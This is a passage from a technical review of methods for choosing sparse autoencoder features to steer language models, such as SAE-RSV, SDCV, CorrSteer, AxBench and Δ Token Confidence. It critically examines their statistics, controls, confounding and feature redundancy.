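Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind STA, studied small samples in *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement*. They steered Llama-3-8B-Instruct towards five behaviours, including sycophancy (agreeing with the user at the expense of the truth) and myopic reward (preferring small immediate gains). For each behaviour, they started with a dense difference-of-means vector computed from 50 pairs of multiple-choice answers, with only one answer in each pair showing the behaviour. They found that 93.6% of the features in such vectors were noisy, and that the vectors captured only 42.2% of the relevant features.

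Both figures depend on how the researchers defined noise. They ran the activations through an SAE with about 65,000 features and listed every feature that was more active, on average, on the answers showing the behaviour. GPT-4o-mini then read a short description of each feature and judged whether it was related to the behaviour. On average, it judged 7.6 features per behaviour to be related and 104 unrelated, so about 93% counted as noise.

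The researchers never steered with individual features to see which ones changed the behaviour, so their 93.6% is the share of features that look off-topic. The share that have no effect may be larger or smaller. For myopic reward, GPT-4o-mini accepted a feature for "urgency and limited time" and rejected one for numeric values. But one test question offers a choice between a penny today and a dollar tomorrow, and a feature for numbers could well affect the answer. SAIF's best batch for French translation also contained features with no visible link to French.

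The 42.2% has a similar weakness. It is the 7.6 accepted features divided by 18, the total after the researchers searched the SAE for relevant features that the vector lacked. A wider search might have found more and lowered the percentage.

The repair, called SAE-RSV, has two stages, and the final vector is

v′ = α₁v − α₂v_noise + α₃v_useful

In the denoising stage, the researchers build v_noise as a weighted average of the rejected features' decoder directions and subtract it from the original vector v. In the augmentation stage, they look for relevant features that the 50 pairs did not activate. They embed each feature's description and score it by its average similarity to the accepted descriptions minus its average similarity to the rejected ones. GPT-4o-mini checks the highest-scoring features, and v_useful is the unweighted average of the decoder directions of those that pass. The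 researchers set the strengths α₁, α₂ and α₃ separately for each behaviour.

The weights in v_noise are questionable because they depend only on how active a rejected feature is when the behaviour is present. A feature that fires at 10 with the behaviour and 9.9 without it contributes almost nothing to v, but the denoising stage subtracts it heavily.

The researchers tested each behaviour on 50 open-ended questions, with GPT-4o-mini judging the answers. Averaged over the five behaviours, the success rate was 37.6% without steering, 45.6% with the original vector and 56.4% with the repaired one. Denoising alone gave 49.2% and augmentation alone 52.8%. Adding the missing features therefore helped about twice as much as removing the noisy ones, although there were far more noisy ones. On sycophancy, SAE-RSV with only 10 training pairs matched a vector built the original way from 1,000 pairs.

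These gains are probably too high, because chance also affects tuning. For corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, the researchers tried 25 combinations of α₂ and α₃. Success ranged from 86% to 98% and averaged 90%, while the original vector scored 86%. Their main comparison uses the highest score, 98%. With 50 test questions, each one is worth two percentage points, so the best of 25 scores is likely to be partly luck.

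### Filtering a dense vector through an SAE

*Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025; not the SpARE team) presents SDCV, a method that removes noise without relying on descriptions. SDCV ranks SAE features by the absolute difference in mean activation between the two groups of examples, keeps the top k, and sets the rest to zero. It then decodes the result back into ordinary activations and adds back the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct. The researchers compute a steering vector from these cleaned activations in one of two standard ways, using either the difference between the groups' means or the weights of a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to tell the groups apart.

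They tested six behaviours on Llama-3.1-8B, with 290 to 1,000 examples per behaviour for building the vectors and 50 prompts for testing them. The table gives the average rise in success rate over the unsteered model, in percentage points, across the six behaviours.

| Features kept | Difference of means | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 19.7 | 17.3 |
| 1,000 | 23.3 | 13.7 |
| 2,000 | 21.7 | 14.0 |
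| 5,000 | 19.0 | 16.3 |
| 10,000 | 23.0 | 12.3 |

Zhao, Wu and colleagues report that filtering generally helps, but they compare the unfiltered vector with the best of the four values of k, chosen separately for each behaviour. At any fixed k, filtering helps the difference of means by at most 3.6 points and makes the linear probe worse. Success does not rise or fall steadily with k. With 300 test prompts in all, chance would produce differences of about three or four points.

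The researchers also amplified the discarded features by factors of up to 12 before computing the vector, and success rates generally fell. This shows that the discarded features do harm when they are many times stronger than usual, but the table does not clearly show whether they do harm at their normal strength.

### Confounded labels

CorrSteer's results on MMLU illustrate confounding by answer format. Gemma-2-2B sometimes answers a multiple-choice question with something other than A, B, C or D, and Cho and colleagues mark such answers as wrong. The label "correct" therefore depends on both whether the model knew the answer and whether it followed the format. The feature most strongly correlated with correctness on MMLU is described as "input fields and value assignments in a form-like structure", which matches the answer format much better than it matches knowledge of any subject.

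When Cho and colleagues forced the unsteered model to choose among the four letters, its accuracy rose from 52.2% to 55.4%. CorrSteer reached 56.3% in the same run without this constraint, and they conclude that it does more than correct the format. But CorrSteer averaged 55.5% over five runs, only 0.1 points above the constrained unsteered model.

They also tested the role of format by removing the formatting features. Of the 25 features selected for MMLU, 11 concerned structure or formatting, such as semicolons, colons and code syntax. The other 14, on subjects such as medicine, mathematics and chemistry, gave 55.12% accuracy, against 55.48% for the full set. On the ambiguous questions of BBQ, the stereotype benchmark, removing the formatting features raised accuracy from 62.06% to 63.93%, and the results varied much less between runs.

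Nearly half of the features in the batch contributed little or nothing on MMLU and did harm on BBQ, although each had the highest correlation in its layer. The experiment does not show that the gain on MMLU comes from knowledge, because the remaining features might push the model towards answering with a letter, as the SAE's constant vector apparently did. The transfer results also suggest this explanation. Features selected on MMLU reached 64.0% on ambiguous BBQ, while features selected on BBQ reached 62.1%, and the two benchmarks have different subjects but share the multiple-choice format.

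Topic can confound a label too. Suppose a model tends to answer from memory when asked about famous people and from the passage when asked about obscure ones. Sorting the examples by which source the model used would then also sort them by fame. A feature for celebrities would score well as a "memory" feature, and suppressing it might change how the model writes about celebrities without making it rely more on the passage.

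The words that accompany a behaviour are another common confounder. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) took the 100 features that best separated written-out reasoning from ordinary web text, in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They inserted a few of the words or phrases most associated with each feature into ordinary text, and between 45% and 90% of the features became noticeably more active. These shares include weak effects, and each feature was classified by its strongest result across several ways of inserting the words, which makes a positive result more likely by chance. In the 14 main combinations, 23% to 66% of the features showed large effects.

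Ma and colleagues used a language model to write counterexamples for the features that did not respond to inserted words. The model wrote text without reasoning that activated the feature, and paraphrased reasoning so that the feature stopped activating. None of the 248 features tested reliably tracked reasoning. Many responded to openers such as "Let's break down" or to the formal style of textbook problems.

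Ma and colleagues suggest that SAE training favours such features. In their simplified model, a reasoning text always contains the same cue, such as the word "wait", which lies along one direction. Everything else that makes it reasoning varies from text to text and is spread thinly over many directions. The sparsity penalty grows with each direction the SAE uses, so the SAE keeps the cue and drops most of the rest. Ma and colleagues offer the model as motivation for their experiments, not as proof. They also limit their conclusion to single features, since many features together could still represent reasoning.

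### What CorrSteer's controls show

Cho and colleagues ran two controls on MMLU to check whether their selection step matters. In one, they randomly shuffled the correctness labels among the examples and repeated the whole procedure. In the other, they steered with randomly chosen features. Accuracy was 6.24% with shuffled labels and 6.29% with random features, against 55.48% with the real selection. They conclude that the improvement comes from identifying relevant features.

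The unsteered model scores 52%, however, so the arbitrary edits used as controls break the model. Of the 49 points between the controls and the real selection, about 46 come from this damage and only about three from an improvement over the unsteered model. A harmless feature with no effect on the answer would easily beat both controls. Part of the damage is to the format, but when Cho and colleagues forced the model to choose a letter, both controls still scored only 28.6%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

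The size of the collapse is puzzling. CorrSteer keeps only features with a positive correlation, and with shuffled labels only layer 1 had one, so the edit should have used a single feature. With real labels, steering with a single feature changed MMLU accuracy by less than a point. Random features should also do little damage under CorrSteer's rule for coefficients, because most features are inactive on any given answer and would get a coefficient near zero. To cause this much damage, at least some of the random features must have had large coefficients. The control edits may therefore have differed from the real one in size as well as in which features they used.

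A fairer control uses unrelated features but matches the size of the edit. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) does this for three related features. It draws the comparison features from 71 that are clearly active but not specific to the behaviour, and groups them into trios whose combined vectors are almost the same length as the original trio's. At the same steering strength, the original trio produced a particular kind of placeholder text in 7 of 72 completions and degenerate text in 4%. One unrelated trio produced degenerate text in 54% of its completions and no placeholder text. Because the edits were nearly the same size, the placeholder text must depend on which features the researchers steered and cannot be a general sign of damage.

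### Tests that expose noise

Shuffled labels are more useful for checking scores than for checking a steered model. The operator keeps the recorded activations, reassigns the labels at random, scores every feature again and notes the highest score. Repeating this many times shows how high a score chance can produce with this sample and this SAE, without relying on the formula's assumptions. A feature is worth keeping only if its real score is higher than nearly all of these maximums. Cho and colleagues' shuffled run gave a highest correlation of 0.038, while the weakest feature they selected for MMLU had 0.115, so chance is unlikely to explain that batch. Confounded features still pass this test, because shuffling also removes their correlation with the label.

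*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) uses a more elaborate version that controls the expected share of false discoveries. It pairs each feature with a "knockoff", an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other features but no link to the label beyond what the real features carry. A classifier then receives both sets, and each feature's score W is the weight of the real feature minus the weight of its copy. For a useless feature, W is equally likely to be positive or negative, so we can estimate how many strongly positive scores are due to luck by counting the strongly negative ones.

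Enkhbayar applied this to 512 features of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, using 4,096 film reviews labeled positive or negative. At a target of 10% false discoveries, 129 features passed. His conclusion that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlation goes too far. Failing only means that the evidence was insufficient, and a feature can fail because it repeats information the classifier already gets from another feature. The 10% guarantee also assumes that normal distributions describe the activations well, which is doubtful for features that are usually zero.

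Resampling checks whether a selection is stable. The operator draws several random subsets of the examples, selects features from each one, and counts how often each feature appears. A feature that ranks highly because of a few lucky examples will drop out of most lists. Some useful features may drop out too if they share a concept with other features, because small changes in the sample then decide which of them ranks highest. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that agreement among the training examples also predicts whether steering will work. Across 36 behaviours on Llama-2-7B-Chat, dense vectors steered more reliably when the activation differences of the training pairs pointed in similar directions.

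A held-out set tests the selected features on examples that were not used to choose them. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, chose candidate features on 7,063 prompts and measured the effects of editing them on another 1,755. If the held-out examples are also used to tune k and the steering strength, the best of many settings will look better than it is.

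Held-out examples from the same dataset usually share its confounders, so a feature for answer format will score just as well on them. To detect confounding, the operator needs examples where the behaviour occurs without the things that usually accompany it, or the reverse. For knowledge conflicts, the operator could select features on NQ-Swap and test them on Macnoise, which alters its passages differently. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) constructs such examples for types of reasoning. One set keeps the reasoning but removes the words that usually signal it, and the other does the reverse. With the signal words removed, features from two ordinary token-level SAEs detected fewer than 5% of the passages where a writer backtracks, meaning abandons a line of thought and tries another. A feature from an SAE trained on longer stretches of text detected 66%.

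## Features that accompany a behaviour without causing it

Unlimited examples and accurate labels would prevent features from reaching the top of a correlation ranking by luck, but some of the top features could still do nothing when an operator steers with them.

### Three sources of a real correlation

Suppose a model answers 200 questions with altered passages, following the passage on 100 of them and answering from memory on the other 100. A feature may correlate with following the passage because it causes later layers to copy the answer from the passage. Alternatively, something in the prompt may cause both the feature and the behaviour. For example, a recent date in the passage might activate the causal feature and also a feature for recent dates that no later layer uses to choose an answer. The feature may also be a by-product of the causal one, such as a feature for quoted text that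 the causal feature activates in a later layer and that does not affect the answer.

In the simplest case, half the passages contain a recent date, and all three features fire on exactly those 100 questions. The model follows the passage on 80 of them, and on 20 of the 100 questions without a date. All the scores are then the same for the three features, but steering gives different results:

| Feature | Fires on (with / without the behaviour, of 100 each) | Correlation | Passage followed, feature switched on for all 200 | Passage followed, feature switched off for all 200 |
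|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 80 / 20 | 0.60 | 160 | 40 |
| Recent date | 80 / 20 | 0.60 | 100 | 100 |
| Quoted text (by-product) | 80 / 20 | 0.60 | 100 | 100 |

Switching on the feature that causes the behaviour everywhere makes the undated questions behave like the dated ones. Switching on either of the other two features doesn't change the answers, because the causal feature stays inactive on undated passages. More data would not distinguish the three features, because their recorded activations are identical.

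A by-product can even rank above the features that cause the behaviour. Suppose two features each make the model follow the passage, one on 50 questions and the other on a different 50, and a later feature fires whenever either of them does. The later feature fires on all 100 questions with the behaviour and on none without it, so its correlation with the behaviour is 1. Each causal feature fires on only half of the 100 and has a correlation of 0.58. Mass steering over several layers makes this problem more likely. The later-layer features that Zhang and colleagues call redundant are an example.

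A ranking can also miss a feature that would steer well. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained SAEs on a tiny artificial model whose true features are known. The model sometimes stored two features as exactly opposite directions, and a single SAE entry matched both, apart from the sign. The entry fired for only one of them, so its activation had no connection with the second feature and removing it changed nothing. Steering through the entry with the sign reversed still produced the second feature precisely. Of the 22 true features with a close match in an SAE, the matching entry never fired for 2 in a well-trained SAE and for 17 in a poorly trained one. Bal treats these figures as a calibration for the easy case. A small check on GPT-2 found one such failure among seven matched concepts.

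### Input scores and output scores

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov separate the text that activates a feature from the text that the feature promotes. Both of their scores start from a list of 20 tokens, which they obtain with the logit lens. This technique takes the feature's decoder direction d and applies the last step of the model, which turns a final activation into one number per token in the vocabulary:

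ℓ = W_unembedᵀ LN(d)

LN is the model's final normalisation and W_unembed is its output matrix. The direction should make the 20 tokens with the highest values more likely.

The input score compares this list with the tokens that activate the feature. For each feature, they took 20 to 100 sentences that activate it strongly from Neuronpedia, a public database of SAE features, and noted the most strongly activating token in each sentence:

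S_in = (noted tokens that are on the list) / (all noted tokens)

The output score requires an intervention. The researchers give the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and raise the feature's activation by ten times the activation of the strongest feature present. Then they look at the model's prediction for the next token. From the list of 20, they take the token that the model ranks highest, with rank r and probability p in a vocabulary of |V| tokens:

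P = (1 − r/|V|) · p

S_out = P(steered) − P(unsteered)

The vocabulary is so large that r/|V| is close to zero for any token the model is likely to write, so in practice the output score is close to the probability of the most likely listed token after steering. Computing the score takes one run of the model per feature and no examples of the concept.

The paper illustrates the difference with two features of Gemma-2-2B. A feature in layer 8 fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of 0.000005. Weak steering with it has no visible effect, and strong steering makes the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength produces a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

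Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features in every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, 6,800 in total, on two measures. Most score high on one and near zero on the other. Only a few score high on both, though the paper shows this in a plot and does not count them. Steering with these few often produces words that commonly follow the feature's top listed tokens. For example, a feature whose top listed token is "contact" made the model write "lenses" repeatedly.

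The two kinds of feature also occur at different depths. Input scores are high and output scores near zero in the first half of the model, and the pattern reverses in the last third. Both scores are low in between. Half of the layers that SpARE edits in Gemma-2-9B lie in this middle stretch, where an output-score filter would discard most features, even though a feature can influence an answer through later layers without promoting any fixed list of words.

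To test the filter, the researchers steered with each feature on 50 prompts and counted how many of its listed tokens appeared in each 20-token continuation. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 without filtering and 1.1 to 1.4 when they kept only features with an output score of at least 0.9. Random subsets of the same size showed no significant improvement. Some of the gain comes from favouring late layers, since features from those layers alone average about 0.8. The test also closely resembles the filter, because both measure whether steering produces the feature's listed tokens. Better evidence comes from AxBench, a benchmark where a separate language model judges the results.

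### The AxBench dispute

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares SAE steering with prompting, fine-tuning and several other ways of editing activations. The task is to make a model include a given concept in its answer to an unrelated instruction. The main test set has 1,000 pairs, each matching a concept with an SAE feature from layer 20 or 31 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B. The concepts come from the features' labels, which describe the text that activates each feature.

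A language model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for whether it includes the concept (C), responds to the instruction (I) and reads fluently (F). The steering score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

The score is the harmonic mean of the ratings, so it is 0 if any rating is 0. Ratings of 1, 2 and 2 give a score of 1.5, and the maximum is 2. An answer that forces the concept into incoherent text therefore gets no credit.

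The table combines the published AxBench scores with the results of Arad and colleagues, who repeated the SAE part and then applied their filter. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training small additions to its weights. LoReFT trains an edit to the activations, and ReFT-r1 is Wu and colleagues' own lightly supervised steering method.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
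| LoReFT | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Dense difference of means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE feature, as published in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE feature, repeated without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE feature, output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE feature, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement from choosing better features, but that figure compares their filtered result with the published AxBench score. The filter raised the score by 86% in layer 20 and by 21% in layer 31 relative to their own unfiltered run. In layer 31, three quarters of the increase from the published 0.140 to the filtered 0.470 came from repeating the experiment rather than from the filter. They suggest that their unfiltered run scored differently because they sampled different instructions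 or because the judge's ratings are unstable. Variation of that size makes small differences between methods hard to interpret.

Because each concept comes with one feature, the filter also removes the concepts whose features it discards. The filtered average therefore covers only the remaining concepts, while the scores for prompting and fine-tuning cover all the concepts. The result shows that the output score predicts which features will steer well, but not that an SAE has a good feature for any concept an operator might choose.

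The concepts came from SAE labels, which should have favoured SAEs because every concept had a feature that supposedly represented it. But the labels describe what activates a feature, and many features do not promote the text that activates them. The low SAE scores may therefore be due more to how people label and choose features than to the features themselves.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested this explanation by relabelling the features. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag each post with topics such as "baseball". For each feature, they computed the share of a post's tokens on which it fires, and predicted that the post has a given tag if the share exceeds a threshold. They compared the prediction with the users' tags through a calibrated F1 score:

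F1ᶜ = 2TP / (2TP + w·FP + FN)

w = (1 − π₀)π / (π₀(1 − π))

TP is the number of posts that the feature correctly marks as having the tag, FP is the number it marks wrongly, and FN is the number of tagged posts it misses. The weight w corrects for the share π of posts that carry the tag, because ordinary F1 is higher for common tags. With the paper's setting of π₀ = 0.001, a false positive counts once for a tag on one post in a thousand and about ten times for a tag on one post in a hundred.

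They then dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts, removed features with an output score below 0.001 and kept the 50 best pairs of feature and tag. They chose each feature's steering strength from 20 values by cross-validation. They developed the method on layer 32 of Gemma-2-9B and left layer 17 and four forums out of the tuning. The resulting features steered nearly as well as the LoRA reference in AxBench, but less well than prompting.

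The choice of concepts again gives the SAE an advantage, because the pipeline keeps the tags that match a feature best, while the LoRA reference comes from the original AxBench concepts. A careful correlational score can be a good guide for topics. Features that Jørgensen and Hansen chose with only the interpretability-based parts of the pipeline, without the output score, were "surprisingly causal of their identified labels". Topics may be an easy case because a feature that detects talk of baseball may well also promote it, whereas preferring a passage to memory has no vocabulary of its own.

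Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference in Language Model Steering*, steered with only the most relevant feature and reduced the strength from token to token, because constant steering often made the model repeat single words. This method did better than steering with a dense difference of means on mathematical reasoning and equally well on the instruction-following test IF-Eval. Xie compares the effect of the reasoning feature to that of appending a guiding token, which fits Ma and colleagues' finding that many apparent reasoning features respond to opening phrases. *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, an open attempt to make a Llama model constantly mention the Eiffel Tower, got better results than AxBench suggests, but steering still worked less well than a plain instruction in the system prompt.

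None of these replies overturns the result on prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen object that the comparison can seem unfair because developers train these models to follow instructions, but an operator choosing a method has no reason to discount that advantage. The replies do weaken the claim that SAEs steer much worse than other ways of editing activations, since part of that gap came from poor feature selection and part from differences between runs.

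### Interpretability and Δ Token Confidence

If many features do not promote what activates them, a clear label should be a poor guide to steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), a different team from those behind STA and SAE-RSV, tested this in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* with 90 SAEs covering three models, five architectures and six levels of sparsity. To measure interpretability, they had a language model describe a feature from 15 text samples and then predict which of 14 other samples activate it. The interpretability score is the share of correct predictions. They measured steering by the AxBench score on 100 concepts per SAE.

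Kendall's τ between the SAEs' rankings by interpretability and by steering performance was 0.298. This statistic is the share of SAE pairs that the two rankings order the same way minus the share they order differently, so the more interpretable SAE was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs (0.54) and absent among the least sparse.

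This result compares whole SAEs, but an operator chooses among the features of one SAE, and there the evidence is even less favourable to choosing by interpretability. Steering with the 10% most interpretable features, rather than all those evaluated, lowered the average score by 35% on Gemma-2-2B and by 19% on Gemma-2-9B, but raised it by 10% on Qwen-2.5-3B. The researchers attribute the gap to how SAEs are trained, which does not account for control over the output.

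Vague labels may explain part of the gap. One of the paper's examples of a feature that steers well but is hard to interpret is labelled "words related to actions or processes in various contexts". Nearly any sentence contains such words, so a judge can easily find the concept in the steered text. A precise label, such as the symbol π in mathematical expressions, is much harder to satisfy, and the feature with that label scored zero.

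Wang and colleagues then proposed a criterion called Δ Token Confidence, which measures how much a feature sharpens or flattens the model's prediction of the next token. For the k most likely tokens, with probabilities p₁ to p_k, they compute

C_k = −(log p₁ + … + log p_k) / k

ΔC_k = C_k(steered) − C_k(unsteered)

With k = 1, only the probability of the single most likely token matters. ΔC is −1.39 if steering raises that probability from 0.2 to 0.8, and +1.39 if steering lowers it from 0.2 to 0.05. Like the output score, the measure uses a neutral prompt ("From my experience,") and a steering strength of 10. Features with a large change in either direction are candidates for steering.

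Δ Token Confidence does not take into account which token becomes more likely. A feature that made the model certain of an irrelevant word would score as well as one that promoted the right concept. The researchers checked whether the model still responded to the instruction with the selected features, and its ratings stayed close to those without selection.

The average scores after selection were:

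| Model | No selection | Output score | Δ Token Confidence | Gain over output score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.328 | 41% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.171 | 0.292 | 0.399 | 37% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.289 | 13% |

The paper's headline figure is an improvement of 52.52% over the output score, which is larger than any gain in the last column. This figure is the average difference, in percentage points, between two improvements that are both measured against steering without selection. Output-score selection improved on no selection by 75%, 70% and 80% in the three models, and Δ Token Confidence by 146%, 133% and 104%. Relative to the output-score result, the average gain is about 30%.

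That 30% is probably too high as well. For each SAE, Wang and colleagues formed several candidate sets from the features with the largest changes, some with only one feature. They ran the steering benchmark on these sets and kept the best one. The output score had to use a set of the same size, so the choice of size favoured Δ Token Confidence. Averaged by model and architecture, Δ Token Confidence still did worse than the output score in 3 of 15 cases. Over all 90 SAEs, its advantage was 0.079 points on the two-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.026 to 0.131), so some advantage is likely.

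After this selection, interpretability no longer predicted steering (τ = 0.08, statistically indistinguishable from zero). The first version of the paper (2025) used the percentage gain from selection instead of the final score and found a τ of −0.07, which leads to the same conclusion.

### A causal filter and the geometry of features

Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, selected features for refusing unsafe requests first by correlation and then by intervention. They ranked an SAE's features by how much more often each fired on safety-related prompts than on neutral text, and kept the top 300. Then they steered with each of these features and summed the absolute changes in the model's next-token probabilities over the whole vocabulary. They discarded features whose total was below 0.01.

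The number of features that remained varied by experimental condition (a combination of model, layer and SAE): 75 in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, 113 in Qwen3-8B, all 300 in Llama-3.1-8B, and exactly 100 in each of the other five Gemma conditions. The repeated 100 looks more like a cap than the result of a threshold, so it would be unsafe to conclude that two thirds of the features in those five conditions had no effect.

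The filter is lenient. A total change of 0.01 means that half a percent of the probability moved from some tokens to others, no matter which tokens, so a feature that slightly changes the choice of punctuation would pass. For each remaining feature, Khan and colleagues then looked for the smallest steering strength, on a scale up to 20, that raised the refusal rate on 100 prompts by 10 percentage points. In layer 20, 73 of the 75 features in Gemma-2-9B and 88 of 100 in Gemma-2-2B achieved this increase. In layer 36 of Gemma-2-9B, only 54 of 100 did.

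In Llama-3.1-8B, all 300 features reached it, which is surprising for features chosen only because they fire on unsafe prompts. The researchers suggest that the larger SAE may contain many features related to refusal. Strong edits in any direction may also make this model refuse more often. The study's controls test whether the predictions beat chance. Ruling out the second explanation would require a comparison with random directions of equal length.

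The study's main question was whether the SAE's weights alone predict how much steering strength a feature needs. The researchers measured each feature's "neighbour density", the average cosine similarity between its decoder direction and the 50 nearest other directions. Features with higher density tended to need less strength. In layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, the rank correlation between density and required strength was −0.55. Elsewhere in the Gemma models it was mostly between −0.29 and −0.51, and in Llama it was about −0.2. The correlation disappeared in layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B, near the end of the model, and among the features of Qwen3-8B that responded to steering.

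The researchers also used the geometric measures to separate features that need a steering strength of 3 or less from the rest. Given one feature of each kind, the prediction picked the easier one in 61% to 82% of cases, against 50% for guessing. It can rank features but is almost no help in estimating the exact strength. In one condition where the researchers compared the two, density was still a better guide than a trial run at low strength (−0.44 against −0.34).

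Some features are probably easier to steer because decoder directions overlap, so steering with one feature also pushes the activation along its neighbours. The neighbours of the easily steered features were about 3.4 times as closely aligned with the average direction of the selected refusal features as the neighbours of the others. Part of a feature's apparent effect may therefore come from its neighbours. A by-product that the model doesn't use could pass a causal filter because its direction is close to that of the feature that drives the behaviour. Khan and colleagues left for future work whether features in crowded regions also cause more side effects.

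### What single-feature tests leave open

The filters test features one at a time, so they may discard some that would be useful in a batch. Suppose a model answers from the passage instead of from memory only when the total push towards the passage reaches 5, and ten features each supply a push of 1. Steering with any one of them changes no answers, so a test on answers would discard all ten, even though steering with all ten together would make the model use the passage. Something similar may happen in SAIF's French translation task, where steering worked only with a batch of features.

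The neutral prompt causes a second kind of wrong rejection. "In my experience," contains no passage, so a feature that helps the model choose between passage and memory may have no effect there. The target answer also changes from question to question, from "Taiwan" to a date or a person, so the output score can't use a fixed list of 20 tokens to represent following the passage. For knowledge conflicts, the operator has to steer with each feature on actual conflict questions and count the changed answers.

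That test is practical for a batch of features but not for a whole SAE. Testing SpARE's 401 features for Gemma-2-9B on 100 questions each takes about 40,000 answers. Testing every feature in the six layers it edits, with 131,072 features per layer, would take nearly 79 million. Operators therefore need a quick-to-compute score for choosing which features to test, and they will never test a feature that causes the behaviour if the score ranks it too low.

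Testing features one at a time also doesn't show whether they are redundant. In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, steering with several Eiffel Tower features at once worked only marginally better than steering with one well-chosen feature.

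## How many features to edit: redundancy and interference

Steering with a batch of features can work worse than steering with just one of them. This happens because of how an SAE divides concepts among its features and how the features' directions combine when many are added together.

### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting occurs when an SAE uses several features for something a smaller SAE represents with one. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a simple case in a 16K SAE for Gemma-2-2B, where one feature fires on tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and another on those that begin with an uppercase "L". To detect splits, they train a classifier on the single best feature for a letter, then on the best two, and so on. They count an extra feature as a split if it raises the classifier's F1 score by more than 0.03.

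Absorption is harder to notice. It affects concepts where the specific case implies the general one, as the word "short" implies "starts with S". An SAE with a feature for each would activate both whenever "short" appears. It can lower its sparsity penalty by building the "starts with S" direction into the "short" feature and leaving the general feature off for that word. The reconstruction stays the same, but the general feature no longer activates on every word that fits its description.

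Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four known features in a 50-dimensional space. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four. When feature 1 could fire only alongside feature 0, the SAE's entry for feature 0 did not fire if feature 1 was present, and its entry for feature 1 became the sum of both features' directions.

They found the same thing in layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B. A feature that detects words starting with "S" (F1 of 0.81) stays off for "short". The feature for "short" points only slightly towards "starts with S" (cosine of 0.12) but fires about five times as strongly as the general feature would. According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), switching off the "short" feature cuts the model's preference for the correct letter by more than 6 logits (the raw scores behind its probabilities), while no other feature's effect reaches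 0.5. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones.

Splitting and absorption both lower the scores that operators use to rank features. Suppose a single feature for a concept would fire on 80 of 100 examples with the behaviour and 20 of 100 without it. The table shows what happens if the SAE splits this feature into four equal parts, or if ten narrower features absorb 30 of its 80 firings.

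| Feature | Fires on (with / without, of 100 each) | Net frequency difference | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole concept | 80 / 20 | 0.60 | 0.28 bits |
| Each of four parts after splitting | 20 / 5 | 0.15 | 0.04 bits |
| General feature after absorption | 50 / 20 | 0.30 | 0.07 bits |
| Each of ten absorbing features | 3 / 0 | 0.03 | 0.02 bits |

If a strong concept is split equally among four features, each scores barely higher than the 0.03 bits of a feature that fires on 60 examples of one kind and 40 of the other. Real splits are rarely equal, so one part may rank near the top while the rest fall below the cutoff, which leaves the list incomplete. If the operator extends the list far enough to include the other parts, it becomes repetitive, because several of its features push the activation in similar directions.

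Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, found that this repetition is concentrated among the features with the largest share of total activation. They examined more than 600 SAEs and counted pairs of features whose decoder directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the median SAE, the quarter of features with the largest share had 1.64 times as many such pairs per feature as the average active feature. Rankings by difference in mean activation are biased towards large activations, so they probably select many of these repetitive features.

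Two features can have nearly the same effect on a model's output even if they rarely fire together. In an SAE for the small model Pythia-160M, Zhang and Wang found one feature that fires on "the" and another that fires on possessives such as "whose". The first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together on only 7 tokens. Even so, the cosine between their decoder directions is 0.74. When Zhang and Wang added each direction separately at positions where neither feature was active, the changes in the model's output were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.94. Another review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), suggests comparing decoder directions to find duplicates and using joint firing as further evidence, but joint firing alone would have missed this pair.

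Choosing a different SAE width doesn't solve the problem. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some features added information that the smaller SAE lacked and improved its reconstruction. Others duplicated information it already had and made reconstruction worse until the researchers removed the smaller SAE's overlapping features. A wide SAE therefore mixes new concepts with finer copies of old ones, while a narrow SAE can merge correlated concepts into one feature.

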